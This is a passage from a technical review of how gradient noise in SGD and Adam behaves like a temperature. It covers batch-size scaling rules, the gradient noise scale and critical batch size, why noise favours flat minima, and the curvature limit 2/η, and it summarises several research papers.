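Adam divides each component of the gradient by a running estimate of that component's typical size, the square root of its average square over recent updates. If noise makes up most of the gradient, the typical size is about σ/√B. Dividing by it is the same as running SGD with a learning rate of η√B/σ, and putting this rate into the SGD formula gives a temperature of

ησ/(2√B).

To keep the temperature constant, the learning rate must therefore grow with √B. Quadrupling the batch size requires doubling the learning rate, whereas SGD would require quadrupling it. If the batch is so large that the gradient is mostly signal, the gradient's typical size no longer depends on B and this argument fails.

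Malladi, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *On the SDEs and Scaling Rules for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms*, derived differential equations for Adam and for RMSprop, a similar optimiser without momentum, and proved that the equations approximate the algorithms. The equations support the square-root rule, which they also confirmed in vision and language experiments. *Effective continuous equations for adaptive SGD* (2025) obtains a family of rules that preserve both the randomness and the optimiser's memory of past gradients, with the square-root rule at one end.

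Training can change even when the differential equation stays the same. *Adaptive Methods through the Lens of SDEs* (2024) discusses an earlier rule for RMSprop that preserves the equation but changes the starting value of the running estimate, and therefore the run. The paper instead proposes choosing settings that preserve a quantity of practical interest, such as the final loss level. For SGD, this gives the familiar linear rule.

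Measured exponents vary more than the theory predicts. McCandlish and colleagues searched for the best learning rate at each batch size B. For Adam and RMSprop, it grew as B to a power between 0.5 and 1, depending on the task, before levelling off.

### Noise that differs between directions

Suppose that a bowl-shaped loss has a different curvature h and noise variance C along each axis. Each direction then has its own temperature, ηC/(2B). If C equals h along every axis, the parameters spread equally far in all directions, so the stationary distribution is round even though the loss is a long, narrow valley. A formula of the form exp(−energy/T) can still describe this distribution, but the energy is no longer the training loss.

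If the noise axes don't line up with the axes of the bowl, the parameters circulate around the minimum on average. Suppose the loss has curvature 1 along one parameter and 10 along another, and every random kick pushes both parameters by the same amount. After a kick, the second parameter returns to the bottom quickly and the first returns slowly, so the path goes out along the diagonal, drops to the first parameter's axis, and comes back along that axis. A kick in the opposite direction produces a loop that turns the same way, so the loops don't cancel. With η = 0.01, the average flow completes a loop in about 200 updates. A grain in thermal equilibrium never circulates like this, because its motion is statistically the same forwards and backwards in time.

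Chaudhari and Soatto (2017), in *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference, converges to limit cycles*, write the stationary distribution for general losses as exp(−Φ/T), where T = η/(2B) and Φ is a function of the parameters that depends on the architecture and the data but not on η or B. When the noise is unequal, Φ differs from the training loss. The most likely parameter values are then not the minima of the loss, and their distance from those minima grows in proportion to η/B. In one constructed example with two minima, SGD settles into a loop around the saddle point between them.

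Φ doesn't depend on the learning rate η or the batch size B, so η/B still determines how strongly the noise favours spreading out rather than settling where Φ is low. The main assumptions of the derivation are that a unique stationary distribution exists and that the circulating part of the motion doesn't change the probability density anywhere.

To see how unequal real noise is, Chaudhari and Soatto computed the noise covariance for small networks on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Its rank, the number of independent directions with any noise, was between 0.3 and 2 per cent of the number of parameters. The spectrum barely changed between 20 per cent of the way through training and the end. They also trained a small network for 100,000 epochs and recorded its weights after each one. If the weights had simply jittered around a minimum, their changes from epoch to epoch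 would have had equal power at all frequencies. Instead, the changes had slow components, the weights remained correlated over very long intervals, and the full gradient stayed large. This is strong evidence that the network wasn't resting near a minimum, but weaker evidence for loops, since weights also relax slowly along very flat directions, which would produce long correlations even without loops.

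*The Kinetics of Training* (Dong, 2026) applied a stricter standard, under which noise counted as a temperature only if it was equally strong in all directions and at all parameter values. The Gibbs distribution and the exponential escape law would then follow. In small transformers, gradient noise, learning rate, batch size, dropout, weight decay and combinations of them all failed this test. The strength of the gradient noise differed by a factor of 2.5 between a state in which the model had learned its task and one in which it was still stuck, and that of the dropout noise differed by a factor of 72. Raising the learning rate changed the speed of learning but didn't help the model cross barriers. Artificial noise of equal strength in every weight passes the test by construction, and Dong used it to heat and cool models deliberately. The experiments cover one kind of toy task, and Dong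 accepts that looser definitions of temperature remain possible for SGD. But the results undermine any argument that applies the escape formula, exp(barrier/T), directly to a learning rate.

Even very simple models can fall out of equilibrium. *Broken Ergodicity and the Violation of the Fluctuation-Dissipation Theorem Lead to Generalization* (2026) analyses SGD on linear regression without a weight penalty. The dynamics change from equilibrium to non-equilibrium behaviour when the model becomes complex enough to fit its training data exactly.

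### The regimes where temperature stops mattering

The derivation of T assumes unlimited training data, but a real training set has a fixed number of examples, P. Sclocchi and Wyart worked out the effect of this limit in a solvable model, a perceptron that outputs a weighted sum of its inputs. The correct label depends only on the sign of the first input, and the other inputs are random. The hinge loss is zero for an example once the output is on the correct side by at least a margin κ, and training stops when every example has zero loss.

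Gradient noise keeps the useless weights at a size proportional to T. They add a random amount to each output, which matters most for examples close to the boundary between the classes. The network classifies those correctly only if the useful weight outgrows the useless ones. As the number of training examples P grows, the nearest one gets closer to the boundary, and the useful weight has to become larger. Its final size is proportional to T·P^γ, where γ is between 0 and 1 in the cases of interest and is larger for problems with more examples near the boundary.

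SGD can leave this regime in two ways. First, if the temperature is far below a critical value proportional to the margin κ, the useless weights are so small that the margin alone determines how large the useful weight must be. Noise is then irrelevant, and SGD behaves like gradient descent on the full data set. Second, the batch size and learning rate can increase together at constant T. The first update makes the useful weight about as large as η, whereas the noisy process would have ended at (η/B)·P^γ. Once B exceeds a critical batch size B* of about P^γ, the first step overshoots that value, and noise does not determine the outcome.

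| Regime | Where it occurs | What sets the final size of the useful weight |
|---|---|---|
| Noise-dominated SGD | T above a value proportional to κ, B below B* | T and the number of examples |
| First-step-dominated SGD | B above B*, η large | η |
| Gradient descent | η or T too small for noise to matter | The margin κ |

In one of the perceptron problems, γ is 1/2, so four times as much data doubles the critical batch size. This explains a limit on the linear scaling rule that is unrelated to the curvature limit 2/λ (where λ is the largest Hessian eigenvalue, not weight decay). T can govern the result without thermal equilibrium, since training stops as soon as the model fits the data.

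Sclocchi and Wyart then looked for the three regimes in deep networks. They trained a network with five hidden layers to separate even from odd digits, and a convolutional network to separate animals from other objects in CIFAR-10. Since deep networks have no single useful weight, they measured how strongly the output agreed with the correct label, averaged over test data. With a small margin, maps of this quantity over B and η had the same three regions as for the perceptron, and the test error also differed between regions. On the digits, the critical batch size grew as P to the power 0.2, so sixteen times the data raised it by a factor of only 1.7. The exponent for each dataset implies a value for the density of examples near the boundary, and these values were close to independent estimates. For the digits, the implied value was 4 and the independent estimate was 6. For CIFAR-10, both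 were 1.5.

The agreement weakens with a large margin, where the output must grow a lot before any example is fitted. The critical batch size on the digits then grew as P^0.4. For the convolutional network, stopping training early removed most of the influence of η and B on test error, so another effect was involved. Weight decay also behaves differently in the perceptron, which has no normalisation. In the noise-dominated regime it acts like stopping early, and there is no settled temperature proportional to √(ηλ).

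### Temperature from fluctuation and response

In thermal equilibrium, temperature relates the size of a system's random fluctuations to its response to a small push. In a bowl of curvature h, a constant push f moves the average position by f/h, while the fluctuations in position have variance T/h. Dividing the variance by the displacement per unit of push gives T. The general form of this relation is the fluctuation–dissipation theorem.

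In *The effective noise of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Mignacco and Urbani applied the fluctuation-dissipation theorem to a single-layer classifier that separates two overlapping clouds of points. For very large numbers of weights and examples, equations from statistical physics describe its training without assuming Gaussian noise or tiny steps. When the classifier couldn't fit all its data, SGD reached a stationary state, and a plot of response against fluctuation was a straight line. A single temperature therefore described the noise at all time separations, which isn't guaranteed outside equilibrium. In a variant of SGD where each example stays in the batch for a while, the temperature was lower over short times than over long ones. When the classifier could fit all its data, the temperature fell to zero by itself as the errors disappeared.

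The measured temperature does rise and then fall with batch size in this setting, but much of that comes from how the learning rate is defined, so it is a poor reason to abandon η/B. In the algorithm used, each example enters the batch with probability b, and the learning rate multiplies the sum of the gradients instead of the average. Each example then contributes a variance proportional to b(1 − b), which is zero at b = 0 and b = 1 and largest halfway. In the usual notation, where η multiplies the average, summing makes η grow in proportion to the batch size, so η/B stays fixed as b varies. At small b, the average pull of the loss shrinks along with the temperature, so their ratio stays roughly constant, as a fixed η/B would imply. If the learning rate had multiplied the average, the variance would be proportional to (1 − b)/b, which falls steadily as the batch grows.

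### The gradient noise scale

Measuring the response to a push is impractical for a large network. McCandlish and colleagues proposed a quantity that is easy to measure during training, the gradient noise scale:

(sum of the variances of the single-example gradient's components) / (squared length of the full gradient).

The noise scale is the ratio of noise to signal, measured in examples. In the apartment model the variance is 1. At w = 5 the full gradient is 2, so the noise scale is 1/2² = 1/4, and a single example gives a good estimate of the gradient. At w = 3.1 the gradient is 0.1, so the noise scale is 1/0.1² = 100.

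The noise scale matters because of what it implies about one update. For a step of size η against the batch gradient, the expected change in loss has two parts: a gain proportional to η, and a penalty proportional to η² that contains the curvature and the gradient noise. Minimising over η gives the best learning rate for a batch of size B,

η_best = η_max / (1 + noise scale/B),

where η_max is the best rate without noise. The expected improvement contains the same factor. In the apartment model at w = 3.1, where η_max is 1, the best rate is 0.0099 for a batch of 1, 0.091 for 10 and 0.5 for 100. The best rate is therefore nearly proportional to the batch size while B is far below the noise scale, and then it flattens. At a batch size equal to the noise scale, an update achieves half the improvement that a noiseless one would. Larger batches mostly waste computation.

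Strictly, the calculation weights the noise and the signal in each direction by the curvature there. McCandlish and colleagues drop the weights to reduce the computation, which is correct only if the curvature is the same in every direction. The simplified quantity can then be measured during training on several processors with almost no extra computation. The squared length of a gradient averaged over B examples is, on average, the squared length of the full gradient plus the total variance of the per-example gradients divided by B. Comparing the gradient from one processor with the gradient averaged over all of them gives two equations, which can be solved for the squared length of the full gradient and the variance.

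The gradient noise scale is easily confused with the "noise scale" of Smith and Le, which is proportional to η/B and so is itself a temperature. The gradient noise scale rises as the temperature falls. In a bowl in equilibrium it is about 2B/(ηh), so it doubles when the temperature halves. This is because hotter parameters sit higher up the walls, where the gradient is larger compared with its noise. McCandlish and colleagues tested this on an SGD-trained classifier of photographed house numbers and an Adam-trained language model. They lowered the temperature 16-fold for a short stretch of training, through the learning rate, the batch size or both. In every case the gradient noise scale rose by a factor of 16 and returned to about its original value when they restored the settings. Few experiments support η/B as directly, although for Adam one would have expected the square root of the batch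 size to matter instead.

They then compared the noise scale with the critical batch size, which they found by training at many batch sizes and tuning the learning rate for each. At their critical batch size, a run needs twice the minimum number of examples and twice the minimum number of updates. The table gives values for whole training runs, counted in images, word pieces or game frames.

| Task | Gradient noise scale | Critical batch size |
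|---|---|---|
| Classifying house numbers | 4,000 | 500 |
| Classifying CIFAR-10 | 2,000 | 900 |
| Classifying ImageNet | 30,000 | 15,000 |
| Compressing and reconstructing house numbers | 2 | 40 |
| Language model | 150,000 | 100,000 |
| Playing the video game Dota, one against one | 300,000 | 3,000,000 |

Critical batch sizes here span almost five orders of magnitude, and the noise scale matches them to within a factor of about 20, which is useful but rough for planning a training run. The noise scale tends to be too high for image classifiers and too low for the network that reconstructs images.

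### The same test on modern networks

*OpenGNS* (Aach, Wang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on a much larger scale, with 433 runs over a dense grid of batch sizes and learning rates. Of these, 180 trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, 178 trained GPT-style language models on 20 billion tokens of web text, and 75 trained diffusion transformers, which generate images by removing noise step by step. The models have between 11 million and 1 billion parameters, and all of them use AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay.

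With the batch size fixed, raising the learning rate of a GPT model by factors of 8 and 16 changed the measured noise scale by nearly a factor of ten. But when Aach and colleagues kept only the learning rate with the lowest validation loss at each batch size, the noise scale followed almost the same path through training in all the good runs, although their batch sizes differed by as much as a factor of 16. Runs that ended with a worse loss followed different paths. For GPT and diffusion models, some pairs of runs were nearly identical when one had four times the batch size and twice the learning rate of the other, as the square-root rule for Adam predicts. These results fit the idea that each task has a best temperature path, which many combinations of settings can produce. They don't test the Gibbs distribution, and the noise scale alone gives no direct information about held-out performance.

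The noise scale also hardly depended on model size at equal training loss. Larger models reached higher noise scales mainly because they reached lower losses. Aach and colleagues had scaled the models with maximal update parameterisation, which adjusts the initial weights and learning rates to the width of the network.

The noise scale predicted too low a critical batch size for the language and diffusion models and too high a one for the classifier. Aach and colleagues defined the critical batch size more strictly than McCandlish and colleagues, as the point where a run needs 20 per cent more examples than it does with the smallest batch. They repeated the analysis with thresholds of 10, 30 and 50 per cent and found errors in the same directions, though at 50 per cent the error for the classifier almost disappeared. They ran most settings only once. For the ResNet, they trained a second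 set with a different random seed, and the noise scale was almost identical while the critical batch size varied by a small factor.

They suspect the assumption of equal curvature in all directions. It is probably least accurate for language, where a few words are extremely common and most are rare, so the loss is steep in some directions and nearly flat in others. The measurements also use raw gradients, before Adam rescales them, and the data set doesn't include the optimiser's internal state, so nobody can use it to compute a corrected noise scale. Until someone measures one, a practitioner can use a small model to estimate a large model's noise scale, but should expect a language model to tolerate a larger batch than the estimate implies.

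## How noise smooths the loss and favours wide minima

Gradient noise can lead training to wide minima in three ways. It averages the loss over a neighbourhood, so narrow dents are less likely to trap the parameters. In thermal equilibrium, a wide valley has more probability because it has more volume. Real gradient noise is strongest where the loss is steepest, so it pushes the parameters out of sharp valleys more often than out of flat ones. These mechanisms rest on different assumptions and imply different effects of a higher learning rate.

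### Averaging over a neighbourhood

SGD never computes the gradient of a smoothed loss, but on average it follows one. Kleinberg, Li and Yuan (2018), in *An Alternative View*, showed this by splitting each update in two. Let y be the point that a noiseless step from the current parameters would reach, y = θ − η∇L(θ). The real update adds gradient noise ξ and lands at y − ηξ. The next noiseless step starts there, so the next value of y is

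y − ηξ − η∇L(y − ηξ).

The noise ξ averages to zero, so this expression averages to y − η∇L̃(y), where L̃(y) is the mean of L(y − ηξ) over the noise. This is one step of ordinary gradient descent on the smoothed loss L̃. In one dimension, the smoothing has width η√(C/B), the typical size of the random part of a single update. Individual runs still scatter around the average, and the smoothing changes during training because C does.

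The width of a Gaussian blur strongly affects how much it smooths the loss. For example, the loss L = ½w² + a·cos(50w) is a bowl with ripples that repeat every 0.126. A blur of width s keeps the bowl's shape and multiplies the ripple by exp(−50²s²/2). A width of 0.01 therefore keeps 88 per cent of the ripple, and a width of 0.05 keeps 4 per cent.

With a = 0.006, the original loss has six local minima between −0.3 and 0.3. Noiseless gradient descent with η = 0.1 can get stuck in any of them. The table shows the effect of noise at the same learning rate when C = 1.

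| Quantity | B = 100 | B = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Width of the one-step blur | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Share of the ripple that survives | 88% | 4% |
| Local minima of the smoothed loss | 4 | 1 |
| Temperature T | 0.0005 | 0.0125 |
| Barrier between the two lowest dents, divided by T | 20 | 0.8 |
| Stationary spread in the bowl without ripples | 0.023 | 0.115 |

The thermal and smoothing pictures lead to the same conclusion here. At B = 100 the barrier is 20 times the temperature, so a parameter in a central dent stays there, and the smoothed loss still has dents. At B = 4 the barrier hardly confines the parameter, and the smoothed loss is a bowl without dents.

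The first and last rows of the table are different kinds of width. The one-step blur is the same in every valley with the same noise, and it acts from the first update. The stationary spread builds up over many updates and depends on the curvature. With η = 0.1 and B = 4, it is 0.115 at a curvature of 1 and 1.1 at a curvature of 0.01. Quadrupling both η and B hardly changes the temperature or the spread, but it doubles the one-step blur.

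Over longer periods, the wider average is the relevant one. *Smoothing the Landscape Boosts the Signal for SGD* (2023) summarises earlier work in which the parameters quickly settle into a cloud whose size depends on η/B, and SGD then follows the gradient of the loss averaged over that cloud. Unlike the one-step version, which requires no equilibrium, this version requires the parameters to equilibrate inside their current valley, though they need not have explored any others.

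Smoothing favours wide minima because it raises the bottom of a narrow valley more than that of a wide one. At a minimum with curvature h, a blur of width s adds ½hs² to the loss. With s = 0.05, the increase is 0.125 for a curvature of 100 and 0.00125 for a curvature of 1. If both valleys have the same original loss, the wide one has the lower smoothed loss.

Kleinberg and colleagues turned the averaging argument into a theorem. If the negative gradient of the smoothed loss always points at least partly towards some target, and the learning rate is small enough, then with probability at least one half SGD gets close to the target and stays near it for a long time. The original loss may have many bad minima, and the noise need not be Gaussian or equally strong in all directions. But the limit on the learning rate is strict. In the ripple example it is about 0.0013, and a blur of 0.05 would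 then need gradient noise about 75 times stronger than at B = 4. The theorem shows that smoothing can work, but it doesn't cover the ripple example at ordinary settings.

Their simulation on a spiky one-dimensional function illustrates the benefit of starting with moderate noise and then reducing it. They ran SGD 100 times from random starting points at each noise level. Without noise, the runs ended in many different local minima. With too much noise, the runs wandered at random. An intermediate level brought them all near the global minimum at 0, but most remained scattered between −1.5 and 1.5. Restarting from that region with less noise brought them closer, because the local minima that remained under the weaker smoothing lay outside it.

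This strategy, called graduated optimisation, solves a heavily blurred problem first and then sharpens it gradually. Sato and Iiduka (2023), in *Using Stochastic Gradient Descent to Smooth Nonconvex Functions*, interpret the usual practice of lowering the learning rate or enlarging the batch as an implicit form of it. For noise with finite variance, they find that the width of the blur is proportional to η/√B, so halving the learning rate sharpens the loss as much as quadrupling the batch. If the noise has heavier tails, enlarging the batch sharpens the loss less. *Explicit and Implicit Graduated Optimization in Deep Neural Networks* (2024) compares four schedules: a constant learning rate and batch size, a falling learning rate, a growing batch, and both changes together.

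There is less evidence that smoothing removes obstacles in real networks. Kleinberg and colleagues trained a ResNet and a DenseNet (two image networks) on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and checked at every epoch whether the negative gradient pointed partly towards the final parameters. It did, except near the start for DenseNet on CIFAR-10. It also pointed that way at 100 random points around each checked position, within a radius longer than any single SGD step. A VGG network didn't show this pattern. Because the unsmoothed gradient already pointed the right way, the ResNet and DenseNet satisfy the theorem's condition without smoothing, and the experiment found no obstacle that noise had removed.

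### More room in wide valleys

The second mechanism, entropy, concerns the probability of ending in one valley or another after a very long run. In the Gibbs distribution, each point has a probability proportional to exp(−L/T). The probability of a valley is the sum over all its points. Near a minimum with loss L₀ and curvatures h₁, h₂ and so on, the distribution is a bell curve of width √(T/hᵢ) in each direction, so the total is proportional to

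exp(−L₀/T) × (product of √(T/hᵢ) over all directions).

Taking the logarithm, multiplying by −T and dropping the terms that are the same for every valley gives the free energy,

F = L₀ + (T/2) · Σ ln hᵢ.

The valley with the lowest free energy is the most probable. Temperature sets the exchange rate between depth and width.

If a sharp valley has loss 0 and curvature 100, and a flat one has loss 0.01 and curvature 1, the bell curve in the flat valley is ten times as wide. The odds of being in the flat valley rather than the sharp one are then 10 · exp(−0.01/T). They rise from 0.0005 at T = 0.001 to 3.7 at T = 0.01 and 9 at T = 0.1, and the two valleys are equally likely at T = 0.0043. With a noise variance of 1 and η = 0.1, the odds are 0.017 for a batch of 32 and 2 for a batch of 8.

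Small differences in width add up when there are many directions. If one valley has 1 per cent more curvature than another in each of a thousand directions, and both have the same loss, the odds favour the flatter one by about 145 to 1. But the approximation breaks down in directions with almost no curvature. As h goes to zero, its logarithm goes to minus infinity, and the bell curve becomes so wide that the valley is no longer bowl-shaped across its width.

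Smith and Le arrived at the same trade-off through Bayesian statistics. The evidence for a model is the probability that it gives to the training labels, averaged over all the parameter values that its prior allows. Near a minimum, their approximation to the negative logarithm of the evidence is

summed loss + ½ · Σ ln(λᵢ/λ),

where λ is the strength of the weight penalty and the λᵢ are the curvatures of the summed loss, with the penalty included in both. The second term penalises parameters that need fine-tuning. Because it contains only the ratio λᵢ/λ, rescaling the parameters and the penalty together leaves it unchanged, which answers one common objection to measuring flatness by curvature alone.

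Apart from constants, this expression is the free energy divided by the temperature, at the temperature where the Gibbs distribution matches the Bayesian posterior. If the energy is the average loss over N training examples, that temperature is 1/N. In the two-valley example, the posterior odds are 3.7 to 1 for the flat valley with 100 examples and about 2,200 to 1 for the sharp valley with 1,000. More data weakens the preference for flatness because the difference in average loss is multiplied by the number of examples.

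Smith and Le tested the evidence on logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, with 800 images of handwritten zeros and ones. When they randomised the labels, the model had lower evidence than blind guessing at every strength of the weight penalty. With the true labels, the evidence was highest near the strength that gave the lowest loss on new images. These results support using the evidence to predict held-out loss, but they can't show that noise finds minima with high evidence, because logistic regression has only one minimum. Smith and Le's proof that noise selects minima in proportion to their evidence assumes that the noise is equally strong in all directions.

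The entropy argument also cannot explain why temperature would matter when the valleys have equal loss. *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Large Batch Training in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2018) points out that the exponential factor then disappears from the odds, leaving only the ratio of widths, which depends on neither η nor B. A network that can fit its training data perfectly has many minima with nearly zero loss, and among them equilibrium predicts the same preference for flatness at every temperature.

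Temperature would then affect only how quickly a run approaches equilibrium. According to the same paper, the time to equilibrium may grow exponentially with the number of parameters. In its experiments on handwritten digits, the curvature fell over 180 epochs at all three values of η/B, and fell fastest at the highest. Jastrzębski and colleagues similarly found lower curvature at the end of training when η/B was higher, in small networks that classified pictures of clothing. Both results fit a process still approaching equilibrium, but they also fit the other mechanisms. Jastrzębski and colleagues themselves described the assumptions behind the two-valley odds as too restrictive to apply directly to practical training.

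A finite training budget limits the useful temperature T from above and below. *Nonreversible Gauge Fields in Fokker–Planck Dynamics* (Ohzeki, 2026) estimates that escaping over a barrier within a given time requires T to be at least the barrier divided by the logarithm of that time, where the unit of time depends on the shape of the valley. Keeping the excess loss below ε in d steep directions requires T to be at most 2ε/d. For example, a barrier of 0.02 and 10,000 units of time require T to be at least 0.0022, while an excess loss of 0.05 in 20 directions allows T up to 0.005. With 100 directions the upper limit falls to 0.001, so no constant temperature satisfies both conditions and the run must start hot and cool down.

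### Stronger noise in steep directions

The third mechanism does not require the noise to be equal in all directions. Gradient noise comes from differences between examples, and the same differences produce more noise in directions where the loss curves more sharply. Suppose every example has a bowl-shaped loss with curvature h, but the minima lie in slightly different places. At any given point, the slopes for two examples differ by h times the distance between their minima, so the noise variance C is proportional to h².

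A direction can also be steep because more examples constrain it. If a fraction f of the examples have curvature k in some direction and the rest have none, the average curvature is fk and the noise variance is proportional to fk². Raising f tenfold multiplies both by ten, whereas raising k tenfold multiplies the curvature by ten and the noise variance by a hundred. So we should expect C to grow as the curvature to some power between 1 and 2.

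Zhang, Yang and Tu (2026), in *On the Superlinear Relationship between SGD Noise Covariance and Loss Landscape Curvature*, derived this range for fully connected layers under local assumptions that suit late training. They measured the power over the 1,000 steepest directions of single layers. It was close to 1 with squared-error loss and higher, up to about 1.4, with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. A power law fitted almost perfectly within each layer, but the power differed between layers and tended to fall towards the output, so no single power describes a whole network.

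For cross-entropy, these measurements contradict the three-factor result's assumption that C is proportional to the Hessian. That assumption requires the model to match the data, so it would have to give each training image's fixed label a probability of exactly 1, which would take infinitely large weights. Zhang and colleagues also found why the two losses differ. With both losses, one direction dominates the curvature of each example's loss, but with cross-entropy, the examples with the highest curvature tend to line up with the steepest directions of the full loss. When the researchers replaced every example's largest curvature with the average, the power for cross-entropy fell towards 1, while the results for squared error hardly changed.

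Noise concentrated in steep directions raises the loss much more than the same amount of noise spread evenly across all directions. In a valley with one direction of curvature 100 and 999 directions of curvature 0.01, a kick along the steep direction raises the loss about 900 times as much as a kick of the same size in a random direction does on average. Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *The Anisotropic Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, used the alignment between noise and curvature to measure how efficiently noise drives escape from a minimum. They derived conditions under which unequal noise drives escape faster than equal noise, and found in experiments that SGD escapes sharp minima better than full-batch gradient descent with equal noise added.

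Unequal noise can also move the parameters along a valley without crossing a barrier. Yang, Tang and Tu (2022), in *Stochastic gradient descent introduces an effective landscape-dependent regularization favoring flat solutions*, analysed a valley with zero loss all along its floor and a curvature across it, h, that varies along its length. The parameters bounce between the walls at temperature T, and where the valley narrows, the walls push them back towards the wider part. The average push is the slope of (T/2) · ln h, the same term as in the free energy.

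Noise along the floor opposes this push by spreading the parameter out. If this noise is κ times weaker than the noise across the floor, the probability of a position is proportional to h^(−κ/2), where h is the curvature across the floor at that position. For two places with curvatures 4 and 1, equal noise (κ = 1) gives odds of 2 to 1 for the flatter place, which is the ordinary entropy result. With κ = 5, the odds rise to 32 to 1. This calculation needs a steady state along the floor, which is a weaker condition than thermal equilibrium. In simulations of a related model, probability kept circulating around the preferred solution, which never happens in equilibrium.

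The second model adds a slight slope along the floor, so the lowest point and the flattest point differ. The lowest point has a curvature of 8, and the flattest has a curvature of 7 and a loss only 0.004 higher. Below a critical noise level, the parameter settled at the lowest point, while above it the parameter moved to flatter places, and did so faster as the noise increased. Even stronger noise made the run diverge, because the learning rate times the average curvature must stay below 2 for training to be stable.

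These models assume that the noise persists on the valley floor, but minibatch noise vanishes there once a network fits every example perfectly. Shalova, Schlichting and Peletier (2024), in *Singular-limit analysis of gradient descent with noise injection*, studied this case for small learning rates η and small injected noise of variance σ². If the noise perturbs the parameters before the gradient is calculated, training keeps drifting along the floor towards lower total curvature, over roughly 1/(ησ²) updates. Randomly changing the labels also causes drift towards lower curvature, over roughly 1/(η²σ²) updates. With η = 0.1 and σ² = 0.01, these times are 1,000 and 10,000 updates. Minibatch noise alone produced no drift on either time scale, so for small steps its influence on the choice of minimum must come mainly before the network fits its data.

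### Hopping between valleys and freezing

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study that early phase in *Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent*. They trained a fully connected network on MNIST with SGD, using η = 0.05 and B = 50. At chosen moments they copied the network and continued training the copy with noiseless gradient descent on the full data set. Without noise, the copy moved down the valley it was already in, so its endpoint identified the valley that SGD occupied when the copy was made.

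Copies from later moments ended in flatter regions with lower test loss. Yang and colleagues measured flatness as the inverse of the geometric mean of the ten largest Hessian eigenvalues. This is nearly the same quantity as the sum of logarithms in the free energy, limited to the ten directions of highest curvature. Flatness also rose during the noiseless training. Yang and colleagues attribute part of this rise to a shift of weight between layers that changes the curvature without changing the network's function, and they argue that the shift affects all the copies similarly. This leaves some doubt about how much of the measured flatness is a property of the function.

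Their test for a change of valley avoids this problem. For each pair of endpoints, they divided the number of test images that both misclassified by the number that at least one misclassified. Endpoints from early copies often made quite different errors, but from a certain moment onwards they all made nearly the same ones. Yang and colleagues call this moment the freezing time, because SGD had stopped moving between valleys. In most settings it came no later than when the network first classified all its training data correctly. Averaged over 20 runs, the endpoints became flatter until about the freezing time and changed less afterwards.

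Kleinberg and colleagues had seen a similar pattern with small image networks. They trained for 300 epochs at a learning rate of 0.1, then restarted from different epochs with a lower rate. Restarts from later epochs reached lower training and validation loss, and ended farther from the initial parameters. The lower rate reduced the noise but did not remove it, so it is less clear which valley each restart came from.

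Yang and colleagues then varied the learning rate from 0.002 to 0.1 and the batch size from 10 to 500, with 20 runs from the same starting point for each combination. To compare settings, they multiplied the number of updates before freezing by η, as in the differential equation. By this measure, freezing came later when η/B was higher. The final networks were also farther apart and in flatter regions of the loss on average.

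For a fixed loss landscape, a simple calculation predicts that stronger noise weakens the preference for flat valleys rather than strengthening it. Consider two valleys that are both 0.01 deep, one with twice the curvature of the other. If the noise variance is proportional to the curvature, the sharp valley has twice the effective temperature, say 0.005 against 0.0025. The escape factors exp(−depth/T) are then 0.135 for the sharp valley and 0.018 for the flat one, so the parameter leaves the sharp valley about 7 times as readily. If stronger noise doubles both temperatures, this ratio falls to 2.7.

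Yang and colleagues resolved this conflict with a model in which the landscape changes as training proceeds. The model has two parameters. The first measures progress, and the second can sit in either of two valleys that move apart as progress continues. The valleys are always equally deep, but one is flatter than the other by a fixed factor, and the ridge between them keeps rising. Both valleys also become flatter, so the noise weakens and the effective temperature falls on its own. The second parameter crosses the ridge easily at first, but crossings later become so rare that it stays in one valley.

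Stronger noise keeps the parameter mobile for longer, so it freezes at a later stage, when the landscape favours the flat valley more. In the model this outweighs the weaker preference at any fixed stage. Their approximate formula gives odds for the flat valley that are proportional to

(ησ)^((r − 1)/2),

where r is the ratio of the two valleys' flatness and σ now stands for a noise strength that falls as 1/B. Quadrupling the noise doubles the odds for r = 2 and quadruples them for r = 3. Simulations with 2,000 runs for each setting also ended in the flat valley more often when the noise was stronger.

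This explanation assumes a near-steady state only while the parameter can still move freely between valleys. The valley where the parameter ends up depends on the run leaving that state at the right time, so the explanation doesn't require a long wait for equilibrium. It also works when both valleys are stable at the chosen learning rate, unlike explanations in which high learning rates make sharp minima unstable. However, it depends on how the landscape changes. Yang and colleagues built the rising ridge and the widening valleys into the model, and the network experiments support the overall pattern more directly than the formula.

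Average flatness increased clearly with noise across the grid, but test accuracy varied only weakly. Yang and colleagues point out that the best of the 20 runs did better at stronger noise. But stronger noise also spread the final networks out, and the best result in a group tends to improve with more spread, even if the average stays the same. Someone who trains a single network would gain much less than the best-of-20 figures suggest.

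## How the learning rate limits curvature without any noise

If every update uses the whole data set, there is no gradient noise and the temperature is zero. The learning rate still limits how sharp a minimum training can settle in. No temperature can describe this limit, because the limit doesn't depend on the batch size or the noise covariance.

### The limit for a bowl

For the loss L = ½hw², one step of full-batch gradient descent multiplies w by 1 − ηh. The parameter approaches the minimum only if this factor lies between −1 and 1, so h must be below 2/η. With a learning rate of 0.01, h must be below 200.

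| Curvature h | Factor per step at η = 0.01 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5 | w halves at each step |
| 100 | 0 | w reaches the minimum in one step |
| 150 | −0.5 | w overshoots, but lands closer each time |
| 200 | −1 | w jumps between two points for ever |
| 210 | −1.1 | w overshoots farther each time, growing tenfold in about 24 steps |

In a quadratic bowl with many parameters, each step of gradient descent multiplies the displacement from the minimum along each Hessian eigenvector by its own factor, 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the curvature in that direction. Descent therefore diverges if even one direction has curvature above 2/η.

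With the standard form of momentum, the curvature limit is 2(1 + m)/η (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021, *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*). For η = 0.01 and m = 0.9, that is 380. Plain SGD with η = 0.1 and the same batch size has the same temperature, but its limit is 20.

### Training at the edge

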